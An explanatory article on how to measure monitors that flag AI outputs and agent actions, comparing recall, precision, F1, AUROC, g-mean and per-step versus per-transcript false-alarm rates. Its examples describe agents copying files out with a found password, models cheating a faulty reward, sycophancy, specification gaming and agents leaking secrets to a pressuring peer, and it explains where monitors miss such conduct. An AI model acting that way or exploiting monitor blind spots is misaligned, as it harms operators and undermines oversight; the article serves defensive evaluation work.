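# Evaluation metrics for monitors that flag AI outputs

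## What a monitor does and what can be counted

A monitor is software that checks an AI system's output for one kind of problem, such as invented facts, instructions for making a weapon, or an agent deleting files without being asked to. It consists of a model that scores each piece of output and a threshold at or above which the monitor flags the piece. The scoring model may be a classifier (a model that sorts text into classes), a probe (a small classifier that takes the AI model's internal activations as input instead of the finished text), or a general-purpose language model prompted to judge the output.

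Companies use monitors because nobody can read everything that a widely used model writes. Monitors miss some bad output and flag some that was fine, and anyone who chooses or tunes a monitor wants to know how often each happens. These error rates depend a great deal on what one counts. A monitor that scores single words has one set of error rates for words, another for whole answers, and another for the alerts sent to reviewers.

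### From score to alarm

An item is the smallest piece of output that gets its own score. It can be a token (the word or word fragment that a language model produces in one step), a sentence or a whole response. For an agent, an AI system that works through a task by running commands and sending messages, the natural item is a single command or message, called a step. A flag is an item whose score reaches the threshold. A flag may go unreported, whereas an alarm is a signal that reaches a reviewer or triggers a block. One alarm may combine several flags. The alarm leads to an intervention, in which a person reads the case, the software blocks an action, or the model stops writing mid-sentence.

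Some monitors look for hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect made-up names, dates and citations by scoring each token as the model writes it. A name usually spans several tokens, so they use the highest token score within it as the score for the whole name. The maximum works well here because only part of a phrase may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". In a trial of the full chain, the system declined to answer when the probe found a high risk of hallucination. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, also score tokens, but they apply the threshold before grouping them. They flag every token that scores above 0.5, then join neighbouring flagged tokens into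 one span.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a classifier for harmful text that estimates, at each token, the probability that the response so far is unsafe. It fires on a single token at 0.975 or above, or on two successive tokens at 0.70 or above. They argue that one threshold alone would react to isolated spikes, while a rule that waits for a long run of high scores could never fire on a very short harmful answer. Once the classifier fires, the verdict stands for the rest of the response, and the surrounding application stops the text, replaces the remainder with something safe, or lets it finish and sends it to review. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a simpler rule in which the operator picks a number *k* and generation stops only at the *k*-th flagged token.

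Catching agent misbehaviour requires checking actions. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to judge each action an agent proposes before the action runs. The model gives one of three verdicts: continue, ask for clarification, or stop. Because it doesn't output a score, operators have no threshold to adjust. They can change how readily the model stops an action or asks for clarification only by training or prompting it differently.

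Some interventions only follow repeated alarms. In Claude Code, a programming agent, a classifier checks each tool call (a command to other software) and blocks the risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user must approve actions manually again, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The monitor in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, runs alongside the agent and can stop a conversation, but the offending action may have finished by then. OpenAI also tells developers that a flag means only that somebody should review the case, not that the agent did anything wrong.

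If a monitor has a threshold, it sets the balance between missed violations and false alarms. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tests a statistical monitor for agents at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. At the low end, the monitor catches most violations but raises many false alarms, while at the high end it raises few false alarms but misses violations. Operators do not always know the threshold. OpenAI's moderation service, which *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses to measure harm, returns a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, but does not disclose the threshold that connects them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with a coarser control. The model can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and the operator chooses whether "controversial" counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

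### The four outcomes

Once someone has established which items contain the problem, each item falls into one of four categories. A bad item is a hit if the monitor flags it and a miss if it doesn't. A good item is a false alarm if the monitor flags it (or a false flag, where several flags go into one alarm) and a correct pass if it doesn't. Statistics textbooks call these true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Four measures follow from these counts.

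| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Recall | hits ÷ (hits + misses) |
| Precision | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes) |
| Base rate | (hits + misses) ÷ all items |

Recall concerns only the bad items and the false-alarm rate only the good ones. Adding more good traffic of the same kind therefore changes neither. Precision has both kinds in its denominator, so it depends on how common the problem is. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

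precision = *r* × *b* ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

If *r* and *f* stay fixed and *b* shrinks, precision shrinks too.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a benign solution or record of work for the same task, so its base rate is exactly 50%. That design is reasonable for comparing 22 language models by false-alarm rate and miss rate (one minus recall), the two measures the paper uses. Precision measured at that base rate would be of little use to an operator whose agents misbehave once in a thousand runs.

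Researchers do not use the names of these measures consistently, so it is safer to check the denominator than to rely on the name. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from agent monitors, depending on the monitor and the dataset, concerned safe behaviour. They call this a high false-positive rate, but by the definitions above it is one minus precision. It does not show what share of all safe runs set off an alarm, which could be far smaller. For responses that contain no hallucination, Min and colleagues swap the labels, so that clean tokens become the positives, and report recall, which is then the share of clean tokens that pass without a flag. Their smallest detector scores 94.83 on a set of mathematics problems, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 5% of tokens.

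Counting any of the four outcomes also requires labels to compare the monitor with, and those labels contain errors. Obeso and colleagues had a language model with web search label the names and dates in their data. A human checker agreed with the model in 84% of 50 cases. When they planted 904 factual errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure found 729 of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered entities as errors. Some of a monitor's apparent false alarms and misses in such data are probably labelling mistakes.

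Other disagreements come from different definitions of what counts as bad, not from mistakes. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the strict mode better fits the labels of Aegis, a public benchmark, and the loose mode better fits those of an OpenAI benchmark, because the two benchmarks follow different policies on what is acceptable. Evaluators also choose when a step starts and stops counting as bad. Gu and colleagues label every step as needing intervention from the first visible sign of risk to the last point at which stopping still prevents the harm. A step can thus count as bad before the agent has broken any rule, and a monitor that waits for the violation is scored as missing the earlier steps.

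### Choosing the unit

An incident is one real occurrence of the problem that a monitor looks for. It rarely fits neatly into one item and may run over many consecutive ones. The first item of an incident is its onset. In text, Lenin and colleagues put the onset at the first character of the passage that makes a response unsafe. If an answer opens with a refusal but then gives the dangerous procedure, the onset is where the procedure begins.

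An invented example shows how much the unit matters. An agent finishes a 40-step job by writing a report of 300 tokens in 12 sentences. One sentence contains a fabricated citation that is 10 tokens long. The monitor flags 4 of those 10 tokens, and it also flags 6 tokens of a correct name in another sentence. The rest of the transcript, which records all 40 steps, has no errors and no flags. Suppose that a sentence, response or transcript counts as flagged if any token in it is flagged.

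| Unit | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token of the report | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 290 |
| Sentence of the report | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 11 |
| Whole response (one step) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 39 |
| Transcript | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | no clean transcript to count |

The monitor looks poor per token but perfect per response, partly because the false flag on the correct name falls in a response that is bad anyway, so it doesn't count as an error. A reviewer who checked that name first would still have lost some time. Which row to use depends on the monitor's purpose. The token figures matter for highlighting doubtful words for a reader, but not for withholding whole responses.

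The unit behind a published figure is not always obvious. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a response after every sentence and blocks it when the score is at or above the threshold. The reported false-positive rate of 7.41% is per response, because a safe response counts as a false positive if any of its checks flagged it. Dividing the number of false flags by the number of checks on safe text would give a different figure for the same monitor.

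Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, the classifier blocked at least one tool call in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. On its own, the figure supports neither claim, because it counts sessions rather than blocked tool calls and doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms.

### A running example

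A company runs AI agents that produce 10,000 transcripts a day, each with 40 steps, for a total of 400,000 steps. On a typical day, ten transcripts contain exactly one incident each, and each incident lasts 5 consecutive steps. For instance, an agent finds a password and uses it over five commands to copy files to an outside server. That makes 50 bad steps a day and 399,950 good ones. The base rate is one in 1,000 per transcript and one in 8,000 per step.

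The monitor scores every step. It flags 80% of the bad steps and 0.1% of the good ones, so its recall per step is 80% and its false-alarm rate per step is 0.1%. The numbers are invented and round, and the day's count comes out like this:

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Bad step | 40 hits | 10 misses |
| Good step | about 400 false flags | about 399,550 correct passes |

The company would first want to know how well the monitor performs per step, measured by simple accuracy or by F1 and AUROC, the summary measures that research papers favour. Its reviewers will care more about how many alarms reach a person each day. The total of 440 flags isn't enough to work that out, because software can merge neighbouring flags into one notice, so the number of alarms depends on how the false flags are spread across the transcripts. The company would also want to know how many of the ten incidents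 the monitor misses altogether. The 40 hits might be spread four to an incident, so that every incident is flagged, or they might cover every step of eight incidents and miss the other two.

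## Accuracy, F1 and AUROC per item

The day's counts in the running example (40 hits, 10 misses, about 400 false flags and about 399,550 correct passes) are enough to calculate four of the summary scores that papers report. Each score treats every step as a separate case. In the formulas below, *r* is recall, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *b* is the base rate, all per step. The true-negative rate, 1 − *f*, is the share of good steps that pass without a flag.

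| Score | Calculation | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct passes) ÷ all items | 99.90% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × *r* ÷ (precision + *r*) | 0.16 |
| Balanced accuracy | (*r* + 1 − *f*) ÷ 2 | 0.90 |
| g-mean | √(*r* × (1 − *f*)) | 0.89 |

Accuracy is the least useful of the four here because bad steps are so rare that it mostly measures how seldom a monitor flags. A monitor that never flags anything is right about all 399,950 good steps and scores 99.99%. The real monitor catches 40 bad steps but scores lower because it also makes 400 false flags.

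F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. It doesn't count correct passes. The monitor's recall is 80%, but only 40 of its 440 flags are correct, so its precision is 9.1% and its F1 is 0.16.

Balanced accuracy is the arithmetic mean of recall and the true-negative rate, and g-mean is their geometric mean. Both give the 50 bad steps as much total weight as the 399,950 good ones. G-mean is lower than balanced accuracy when the two rates are unequal, so a monitor that flags nothing or everything gets 0.5 for balanced accuracy but 0 for g-mean.

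### What the base rate changes

Suppose the monitor keeps its recall of 80% and its false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and only the share of bad steps changes.

| Bad steps | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy | g-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,000 | 99.90% | 9.1% | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 80 | 99.65% | 91.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 2 | 89.95% | 99.9% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

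Accuracy falls as F1 rises, even though the monitor is the same. A developer who tested it on a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad items could truthfully report an F1 of 0.89, while the company would see 0.16 in its own traffic. Balanced accuracy and g-mean don't change because they are calculated from recall and the false-alarm rate, which stay constant only if the kinds of good and bad items stay the same. If the benchmark's good items are easier to recognise than real ones, the false-alarm rate will rise in deployment and every score in the table will change.

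Medical statisticians also object to F1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome and judges each by two criteria, and only F1 meets neither. The review also classes accuracy and F1 as improper at most decision thresholds, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with the right probabilities. It recommends AUROC together with a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, and a measure of practical benefit.

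### Scores that need no threshold

Everything above depends on where the operator sets the threshold. To remove that dependence, researchers try every possible threshold and plot recall against the false-alarm rate. The line they get is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. It equals the probability that a random bad item scores above a random good one, with ties counted half:

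AUROC = P(bad scores higher) + ½ × P(tie).

AUROC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Like g-mean, it doesn't change with the base rate. The running example contains about 20 million pairs of one bad and one good step, but its counts come from a single threshold, so they provide little information about how the monitor ranks those pairs. A monitor with 80% recall at a 0.1% false-alarm rate can have an AUROC anywhere from 0.80 to just under 1.

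If a monitor gives only a yes or a no, a pair ties whenever both items get the same verdict, and the AUROC formula reduces to balanced accuracy. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues leave such monitors out of their AUROC comparison because they consider AUROC undefined for them. Min and colleagues include them and report that their best token-level detector, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 on four benchmarks, beats the strongest yes-or-no critic model by 0.04 to 0.09. They regard the graded score as a genuine advantage of their detector. It helps an operator who wants to move the threshold, but some of the margin may come from the ties.

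Partial AUROC keeps only the part of the ROC curve that an operator might use. With *F* as the highest false-alarm rate of interest,

partial AUROC = (1 ÷ *F*) × area under the ROC curve from 0 to *F*.

In this form, partial AUROC is the average recall over false-alarm rates up to *F*. A monitor that flags at random scores *F* ÷ 2, so two partial AUROCs are comparable only if they use the same *F*.

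The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. The area under it (AUPRC), which researchers often calculate as average precision, is roughly the precision with the threshold set at each bad item's score, averaged over all the bad items. A random monitor has an AUPRC near the base rate, which is 1 in 8,000 in the running example.

Many researchers prefer AUPRC when the problem is rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to scoring image-analysis software, gives an example in which AUROC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32, and treats the lower figure as more intuitive. Min and colleagues call AUPRC more informative for their data because hallucinated tokens are rare.

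McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that rarity is a reason to prefer it. They rewrite both areas as averages over the bad items. For each bad item, set the threshold at its score *t* and read off the false-alarm rate *f*(*t*) and the share of all items above the threshold, *q*(*t*). Then

AUROC = 1 − average of *f*(*t*), and

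AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *b*) × average of *f*(*t*) ÷ *q*(*t*).

Dividing by *q*(*t*) makes false alarms near the top of the ranking count for more, since few items score that high. In the running example, if 100 good steps outrank the highest-scoring bad step, moving that bad step above them raises precision at that step from 1/101 to 1 and average precision over the 50 bad steps by about 0.02. If instead the lowest-scoring bad step has 100,100 good steps above it and moves past 100 of them, average precision barely changes. AUROC rises by 0.000005 in both cases.

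McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, the bad items with low scores matter most, and raising their scores adds little to AUPRC. Optimising for AUPRC can also favour groups in which the problem is common. They simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly picked whichever change raised AUPRC most. The ranking improved mainly in the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it got worse in the 1% group. If developers used AUPRC to tune a monitor that covers frequent minor violations and rare severe ones, it could likewise improve mainly on the minor ones and even get worse on the severe ones.

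The 0.32 in the imaging example is still correct, and it gives information about precision that the 0.95 leaves out if the test data have the same base rate as the real traffic. Min and colleagues pool tokens only from responses that contain an error, so their AUPRC is computed on data with a higher share of hallucinations than ordinary output.

### Why researchers score single items

Scoring per item is appealing in large part because it provides more data. Ten incidents give 50 bad steps, and a few long answers give thousands of labelled tokens. Obeso and colleagues needed only 2,000 annotated samples per model to repeat their long-form results on three more models.

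The extra data add less information than their number suggests, because neighbouring items resemble each other. If the 50 bad steps were independent, a measured recall of 80% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the monitor always flags all five steps of an incident or none of them, there are effectively only ten observations, and the standard error is about 13 points. Resampling whole incidents or transcripts, instead of single steps, gives error bars that account for this dependence. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) similarly resample whole questions to get confidence intervals for a model's accuracy.

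Item labels are also useful in training. A probe can learn from an error signal at each token, but only if the labels line up with the tokens. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) chooses its training set for this reason. The set labels people, dates and citations in the original text as supported, unsupported or undecidable, whereas a common alternative splits the text into separate claims and loses the alignment. A score per incident can't provide a signal at each token because it doesn't show which tokens the probe got wrong.

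Item-level AUROC also makes monitors easier to compare. It depends only on how a monitor ranks items, so monitors can be compared even if their scores use different scales, and no shared threshold is needed. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) uses it to compare its detector with other methods on two language models. Its best variants average 0.762 and 0.753, which is 0.12 and 0.20 above the best competing signal. But the comparison has to leave out several well-known methods because they score whole answers. It does include one method that normally gives a single score per answer, adapted to score tokens. That method's AUROC was below 0.5, worse than chance, which probably reflects the adaptation more than the method. Papers can use AUROC to compare monitors only when the monitors score the same unit and are tested on similar data.

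### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which is convenient for a researcher who doesn't know where the monitor will run. But an operator has to choose one, and no operator would choose most of the thresholds that go into AUROC. McDermott and colleagues make the same distinction between comparing models in general and choosing one for a known use.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is recall averaged evenly over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so rates above 1% make up 99% of the average. In the running example, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step means 4,000 false flags a day, compared with 50 bad steps. The best probes of Obeso and colleagues reach an AUROC of about 0.9 on long texts, yet at a false-alarm rate of 10% they find only about two-thirds of the hallucinated entities. The same rate per step would give the company about 40,000 false flags a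 day. At much lower false-alarm rates, a monitor with a high AUROC may detect nothing. Partial AUROC avoids this problem only if *F* is small enough, and even *F* = 1% is high for the running example.

The usual AUROC also pools items from all transcripts, so long transcripts and long incidents count for more. If nine incidents last 3 steps each and a tenth lasts 27, the tenth contains half of the bad steps. A monitor that flags every step of the tenth incident and misses the other nine incidents has a recall of 50% per step and 10% per incident. If it ranks the tenth incident's steps above all good steps and the other bad steps at random, its AUROC is 0.75.

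*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) calculates AUROC over the whole dataset and also separately for each response, because a deployed monitor processes one response at a time. Averaging over responses gives long and short ones equal weight, but it leaves out every response without bad tokens, since AUROC is undefined for those. In the running example, this would exclude 9,990 of the 10,000 transcripts and most of the false flags.

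Order in time doesn't affect AUROC either. When the agent uses five commands to copy files to an outside server, flagging four of them counts the same whether the monitor misses the first or the last. Monitors with equal AUROC can therefore fire at quite different points in a run. The same paper recovers some of this information by comparing tokens at each position within a hallucinated passage with correct tokens, since the first token may be easier or harder to detect than later ones.

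### F1 against g-mean

Much recent work on monitoring concerns chains of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. Researchers call a model monitorable if a monitor that reads this text can detect misbehavior or improper influences on the model's answer. They want a single number for this property to compare models, but they disagree about which number to use.

Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI argue for g-mean over F1 in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). A blog post, *CoT monitorability*, lays out the reasoning, which turns on how F1 depends on the base rate:

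F1 = 2*br* ÷ (*b*(1 + *r*) + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose five models have equally transparent reasoning, so the same monitor gets 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate on each. They misbehave in 90%, 50%, 20%, 5% and 1% of runs. The g-mean is 0.99 for all five, but by the formula, F1 falls from 0.99 for the worst-behaved model to 0.66 for the best-behaved. (The post gives 0.33 for the latter, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) A reader who took F1 as a measure of transparency would think the safest model was the hardest to monitor.

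A useless monitor can also have a high F1. If a model misbehaves in 99.9% of runs, flagging every run gives an F1 above 0.99 but a g-mean of zero.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models to reason more briefly, then added misleading cues to medical questions, such as a claim that doctors most often choose a particular answer. In one model, the training raised the effect of that cue from 25 to 39 percentage points. F1 would have mixed this change with what they wanted to measure, which was whether the reasoning still revealed the cue's influence.

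The argument settles which score to use for comparing models, but an operator also has to consider how many flags are false, because somebody has to read them. Half of the flags on the best-behaved of the five imaginary models are false. F1 reflects the share of flags that are false, but g-mean doesn't. If the false-alarm rate in the running example rose from 0.1% to 1%, false flags would rise from 400 to 4,000 a day and precision would fall from 9.1% to 1.0%, while the g-mean would fall only from 0.894 to 0.890.

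G-mean also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. The post acknowledges this and compares a monitor with 64% recall and no false alarms to one with 80% for both recall and true-negative rate. Both have a g-mean of 0.8. The post's concern is the 36% of misbehaviour that the first monitor misses. In the running example the second monitor looks worse, since it catches 40 bad steps instead of 32 but raises about 80,000 false flags a day. Which monitor is better depends on how bad misses are compared with false alarms, and g-mean doesn't take this into account.

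Papers on chains of thought usually report the square of g-mean, which is recall times the true-negative rate. A monitor that flags at random scores at most 0.25 on average, which Ivanova and colleagues use as the chance level.

The calculation is more complicated when nobody knows which individual answers are bad. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 20% of the time, and 50% of the time when a hint points to it. The hint must be responsible for at least 30 of those 50 percentage points, or 60% of the hinted answers, but nobody can tell which ones. Lewis-Lim and colleagues follow Guan and colleagues in dividing the monitor's flag rate on hinted answers by this 60%, capping the result at 1. A monitor that flags 45% of the hinted answers gets an adjusted recall of 0.75, and one that flags 60% gets 1, even if it flags the wrong ones. The score multiplies adjusted recall by the geometric mean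 of two true-negative rates, one from runs with the hint in which the model gave a different answer and one from runs without the hint. If both rates are 98%, the first monitor scores about 0.74.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports two versions of the score for models trained with a faulty reward, which they can exploit by cheating. The versions differ in how they treat a flag on the model's reasoning in a run where it doesn't cheat. One counts the flag as a mistake, while the other gives credit for it because the reasoning may still show that the model is pursuing the faulty reward.

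The combined score, squared g-mean, often hides a simpler result. In one test from *Value Leakage* (2026), a paper on how models' own values bias their answers, both true-negative rates are at or near 1 for every model, so differences in squared g-mean come mostly from adjusted recall. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) uses recall as its main measure and adds squared g-mean for comparison with earlier work. When a casual remark or a pattern in the prompt had swayed the model, squared g-mean was 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81 in four kinds of task, while Guan and colleagues report roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across their own tests. The gap is informative, but reporting recall and the false-alarm rate side by side would show where it comes from, and readers could still calculate g-mean from them.

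### Miss and false-alarm rates in AutoMonitor-Bench

Yang and colleagues' AutoMonitor-Bench pairs each example of misbehaviour with a benign one and reports the two rates separately. Its 3,010 samples fall into three groups. Safety and permission violations (1,172 samples) include harmful answers and insecure code. Sycophancy and bias (962) covers answers that a misleading cue has changed. Specification gaming (876) covers work that exploits a loophole in the task, such as inventing references when nobody will check them.

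Both halves of each pair answer the same request, so differences between requests don't confound the comparison. For sycophancy, Yang and colleagues kept only cases in which the model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the cued wrong answer with it. For specification gaming, two experts had to agree on the label. These rules make the labels more trustworthy but also remove borderline cases, which a real monitor can't avoid.

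The evaluation covered 12 proprietary and 10 open models, most costing less than $10 per million output tokens, so the results don't show what the most expensive models can do. Each model judged a whole response or record of work. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash had the lowest miss rates, while GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast raised the fewest false alarms. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between miss rate and false-alarm rate was −0.54). On the fitted line, a model with no misses would wrongly flag 49% of benign samples, and one that missed 70% would wrongly flag about 20%.

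That line runs through 22 different models, so it doesn't predict what would happen if an operator moved one monitor's threshold. These monitors have no threshold to move because they answer only yes or no, but changing the prompt can shift the balance between misses and false alarms. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for a positive verdict, misses of safety violations fell noticeably and false alarms rose sharply.

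They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on examples of misbehaviour. Training on sycophancy in question answering cut its miss rate on harmful answers from 17% to 2% but raised its false-alarm rate from 51% to 93%. At the benchmark's 50% base rate, these figures correspond to a drop in F1 from 0.71 to 0.67, which is also what a monitor that flags everything would score. The g-mean drops much further, from 0.64 to 0.26, so it shows the deterioration more clearly here.

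Training on insecure code worked much better on that one task. The miss rate fell from 59% to zero and the false-alarm rate from 29% to 3%, but the same model then missed 86% of specification gaming in code, up from 49%. Outside the benchmark, even the improved error rates could produce mostly false alarms. In the running example, a monitor that caught all ten bad transcripts and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones would flag about 310 transcripts a day, about 300 of them clean.

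## How false alarms add up over steps, responses and transcripts

Yang and colleagues measured false alarms on whole responses and records of work. The monitor in the running example has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, and each clean transcript has 40 steps that it could wrongly flag. If reviewers open whole transcripts, the company needs to know how many clean transcripts contain at least one false flag.

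### The compounding formula

Let *p* be the false-alarm rate per item and *n* the number of items in a clean transcript. If the monitor's errors are independent, it passes each item with probability 1 − *p* and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In the running example, the chance that a clean transcript contains at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or 3.9%. About 392 of the 9,990 clean transcripts a day would contain a false flag, so nearly every one of the 400 false flags would be the only one in its transcript.

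Errors are often not independent. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, without independence, the false alarm rate per transcript can lie anywhere between the rate per step, *p*, and *np* for a transcript of *n* steps (or 1, if *np* is larger than 1). It can't be lower than *p* because one flagged step is enough to flag the transcript. It can't be higher than *np* because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. The rate is *p* if the monitor flags either every step of a transcript or none, and *np* if it never flags two steps in the same transcript.

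With *p* = 5%, the share of clean transcripts with a false flag is:

| Items per transcript | Lowest possible | Independent errors | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

A monitor that flags only the final message of every 20-step run has a false-alarm rate of 5% per step and 100% per transcript.

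The company's 400 daily false flags could fall in as few as 10 clean transcripts or as many as 400. If the flags come in runs of five, the 80 runs affect at most 80 transcripts. A per-item rate therefore doesn't determine a per-transcript rate. Testing the monitor on more steps would estimate the 0.1% rate more precisely but wouldn't narrow the range of 10 to 400 transcripts.

The possible range of false alarm rates per response is especially wide for monitors that score tokens. Min and colleagues' smallest detector wrongly flags about 5% of the tokens in correct mathematics answers. If these errors were independent, an answer of 300 tokens would almost certainly contain at least one. Without that assumption, the share of correct answers with a false flag could be anywhere from 5%, if the errors fill a few answers completely, to 100%, if they are spread across all of them.

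False alarms also add up over the responses in a conversation. If SentGuard's false alarm rate of 7.41% per safe response held throughout a conversation, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten safe responses would be 54% if errors were independent. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 7% to 74%.

### Where flags fall

Neighbouring steps share much of their context, so errors tend to repeat. A monitor that mistakes a dummy password for a real one will probably do so at every step that uses it. Transcripts also differ in how suspicious they look. Suppose 1% of the company's clean transcripts are authorised security tests, and the monitor flags a tenth of their steps at random and none in the others. The average false alarm rate is still 0.1% per step, but only about 98 clean transcripts a day contain a flag, instead of 392.

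False flags can also be spread more evenly across transcripts than they would be by chance. If every agent loads its credentials at step 3 and all the monitor's false flags occur there, no transcript gets more than one, and the false-alarm rate per transcript reaches its maximum of 4%.

Longer runs are more likely to contain a false flag, even if errors are independent. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, a 400-step run has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, and a 1,000-step run has a 63% chance. A per-transcript rate measured on a benchmark of short tasks will therefore usually be too low for long jobs, and users with the longest jobs will see the most false alarms.

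### What happens to recall

The arithmetic is the same for hits. With 80% recall per step and independent errors, the monitor would miss all five steps of an incident only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵), so it would almost always flag at least one step in each of the ten incidents. If it instead flags either every step of an incident or none, it finds eight. The gap is wider for a weaker monitor. At 20% recall per step, independent errors would give 67% recall per incident, but the true figure could be as low as 20%.

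Clustering therefore helps the operator when false flags cluster, but hurts when hits do. Precision depends on both. If all errors are independent, about 402 transcripts a day contain a flag and 10 of those contain an incident, so precision per transcript is 2.5%. If hits and false flags both come in runs of five, with at most one run per transcript, 88 transcripts a day contain a flag and 8 of those contain an incident, so precision is 9.1%, the same as per step.

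### An experiment with recruited agents

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured both kinds of rate for the same monitor. In each episode, a target agent holds a secret, such as a software deployment token, that its operator has told it never to share. A peer agent keeps asking for the secret for up to 20 rounds. In the test with Qwen3-32B, an open model, the target leaked the secret in 38 episodes and refused throughout in 51.

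A probe scored each call to the target's model before the model wrote its output. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in separate control episodes, in which the peer never asks for the secret. Refusing episodes had a median of 23 scored calls, so if errors were independent at that rate, about 69% of these episodes would have at least one flag. The probe flagged 59% of them, which Raghav attributes to flags clustering in the same episodes.

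The difference between 59% and 69% is weaker evidence of clustering than it appears. With 51 episodes, the standard error of the 59% is about 7 points, and the 69% assumes that every episode had the median length. In the control episodes of the same test, the probe's 16 flags fell in 12 of 19 episodes, which is about what independent errors would produce. Whether or not false alarms cluster, a probe that flags roughly one harmless call in twenty would have interrupted more than half of the episodes in which the target kept the secret.

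Raghav also tried a stricter threshold for the probe, chosen so that about one refusing episode in twenty contained a flag. Raghav then tested Jev, a commercial model that monitors the conversation text. Jev's threshold was low enough that it flagged nearly as many calls in refusing episodes as the probe did at its original threshold.

| Monitor and threshold | Leaking calls flagged | Leaking episodes flagged | Calls flagged in refusing episodes | Refusing episodes flagged |
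|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, set per call | 31 of 38 | 33 of 38 | 77 of 1,407 | 30 of 51 |
| Probe, set per episode | 8 of 38 | 10 of 38 | 2 of 1,407 | 2 of 51 |
| Jev, similar rate per call | 10 of 38 | 28 of 38 | 68 of 1,407 | 31 of 51 |

Keeping the false-alarm rate near 5% per episode reduced the number of leaking episodes the probe caught from 33 to 10. That result is somewhat optimistic because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes. A threshold set on the training episodes flagged 29% of refusing test episodes instead of 5%. The recall of 26% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3% to 58%. Requiring a second, text-based detector to agree before stopping the agent didn't help, since the best combination caught only 9 leaking episodes.

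Recall can depend heavily on whether it is measured per call or per episode. Jev flagged 26% of leaking calls but 74% of leaking episodes, because a flag on any earlier call in the episode also counts. The 74% is misleading on its own, because Jev also flagged 61% of the episodes in which nothing leaked. It was therefore not much better than chance at telling leaking episodes from the others.

### Retries and repeated checks

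Retries also create more chances for false alarms. If an agent makes ten safe attempts at each task and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of attempts, about 40% of tasks will have at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. To keep false flags to 5% of tasks, the operator needs a stricter threshold, which lowers recall.

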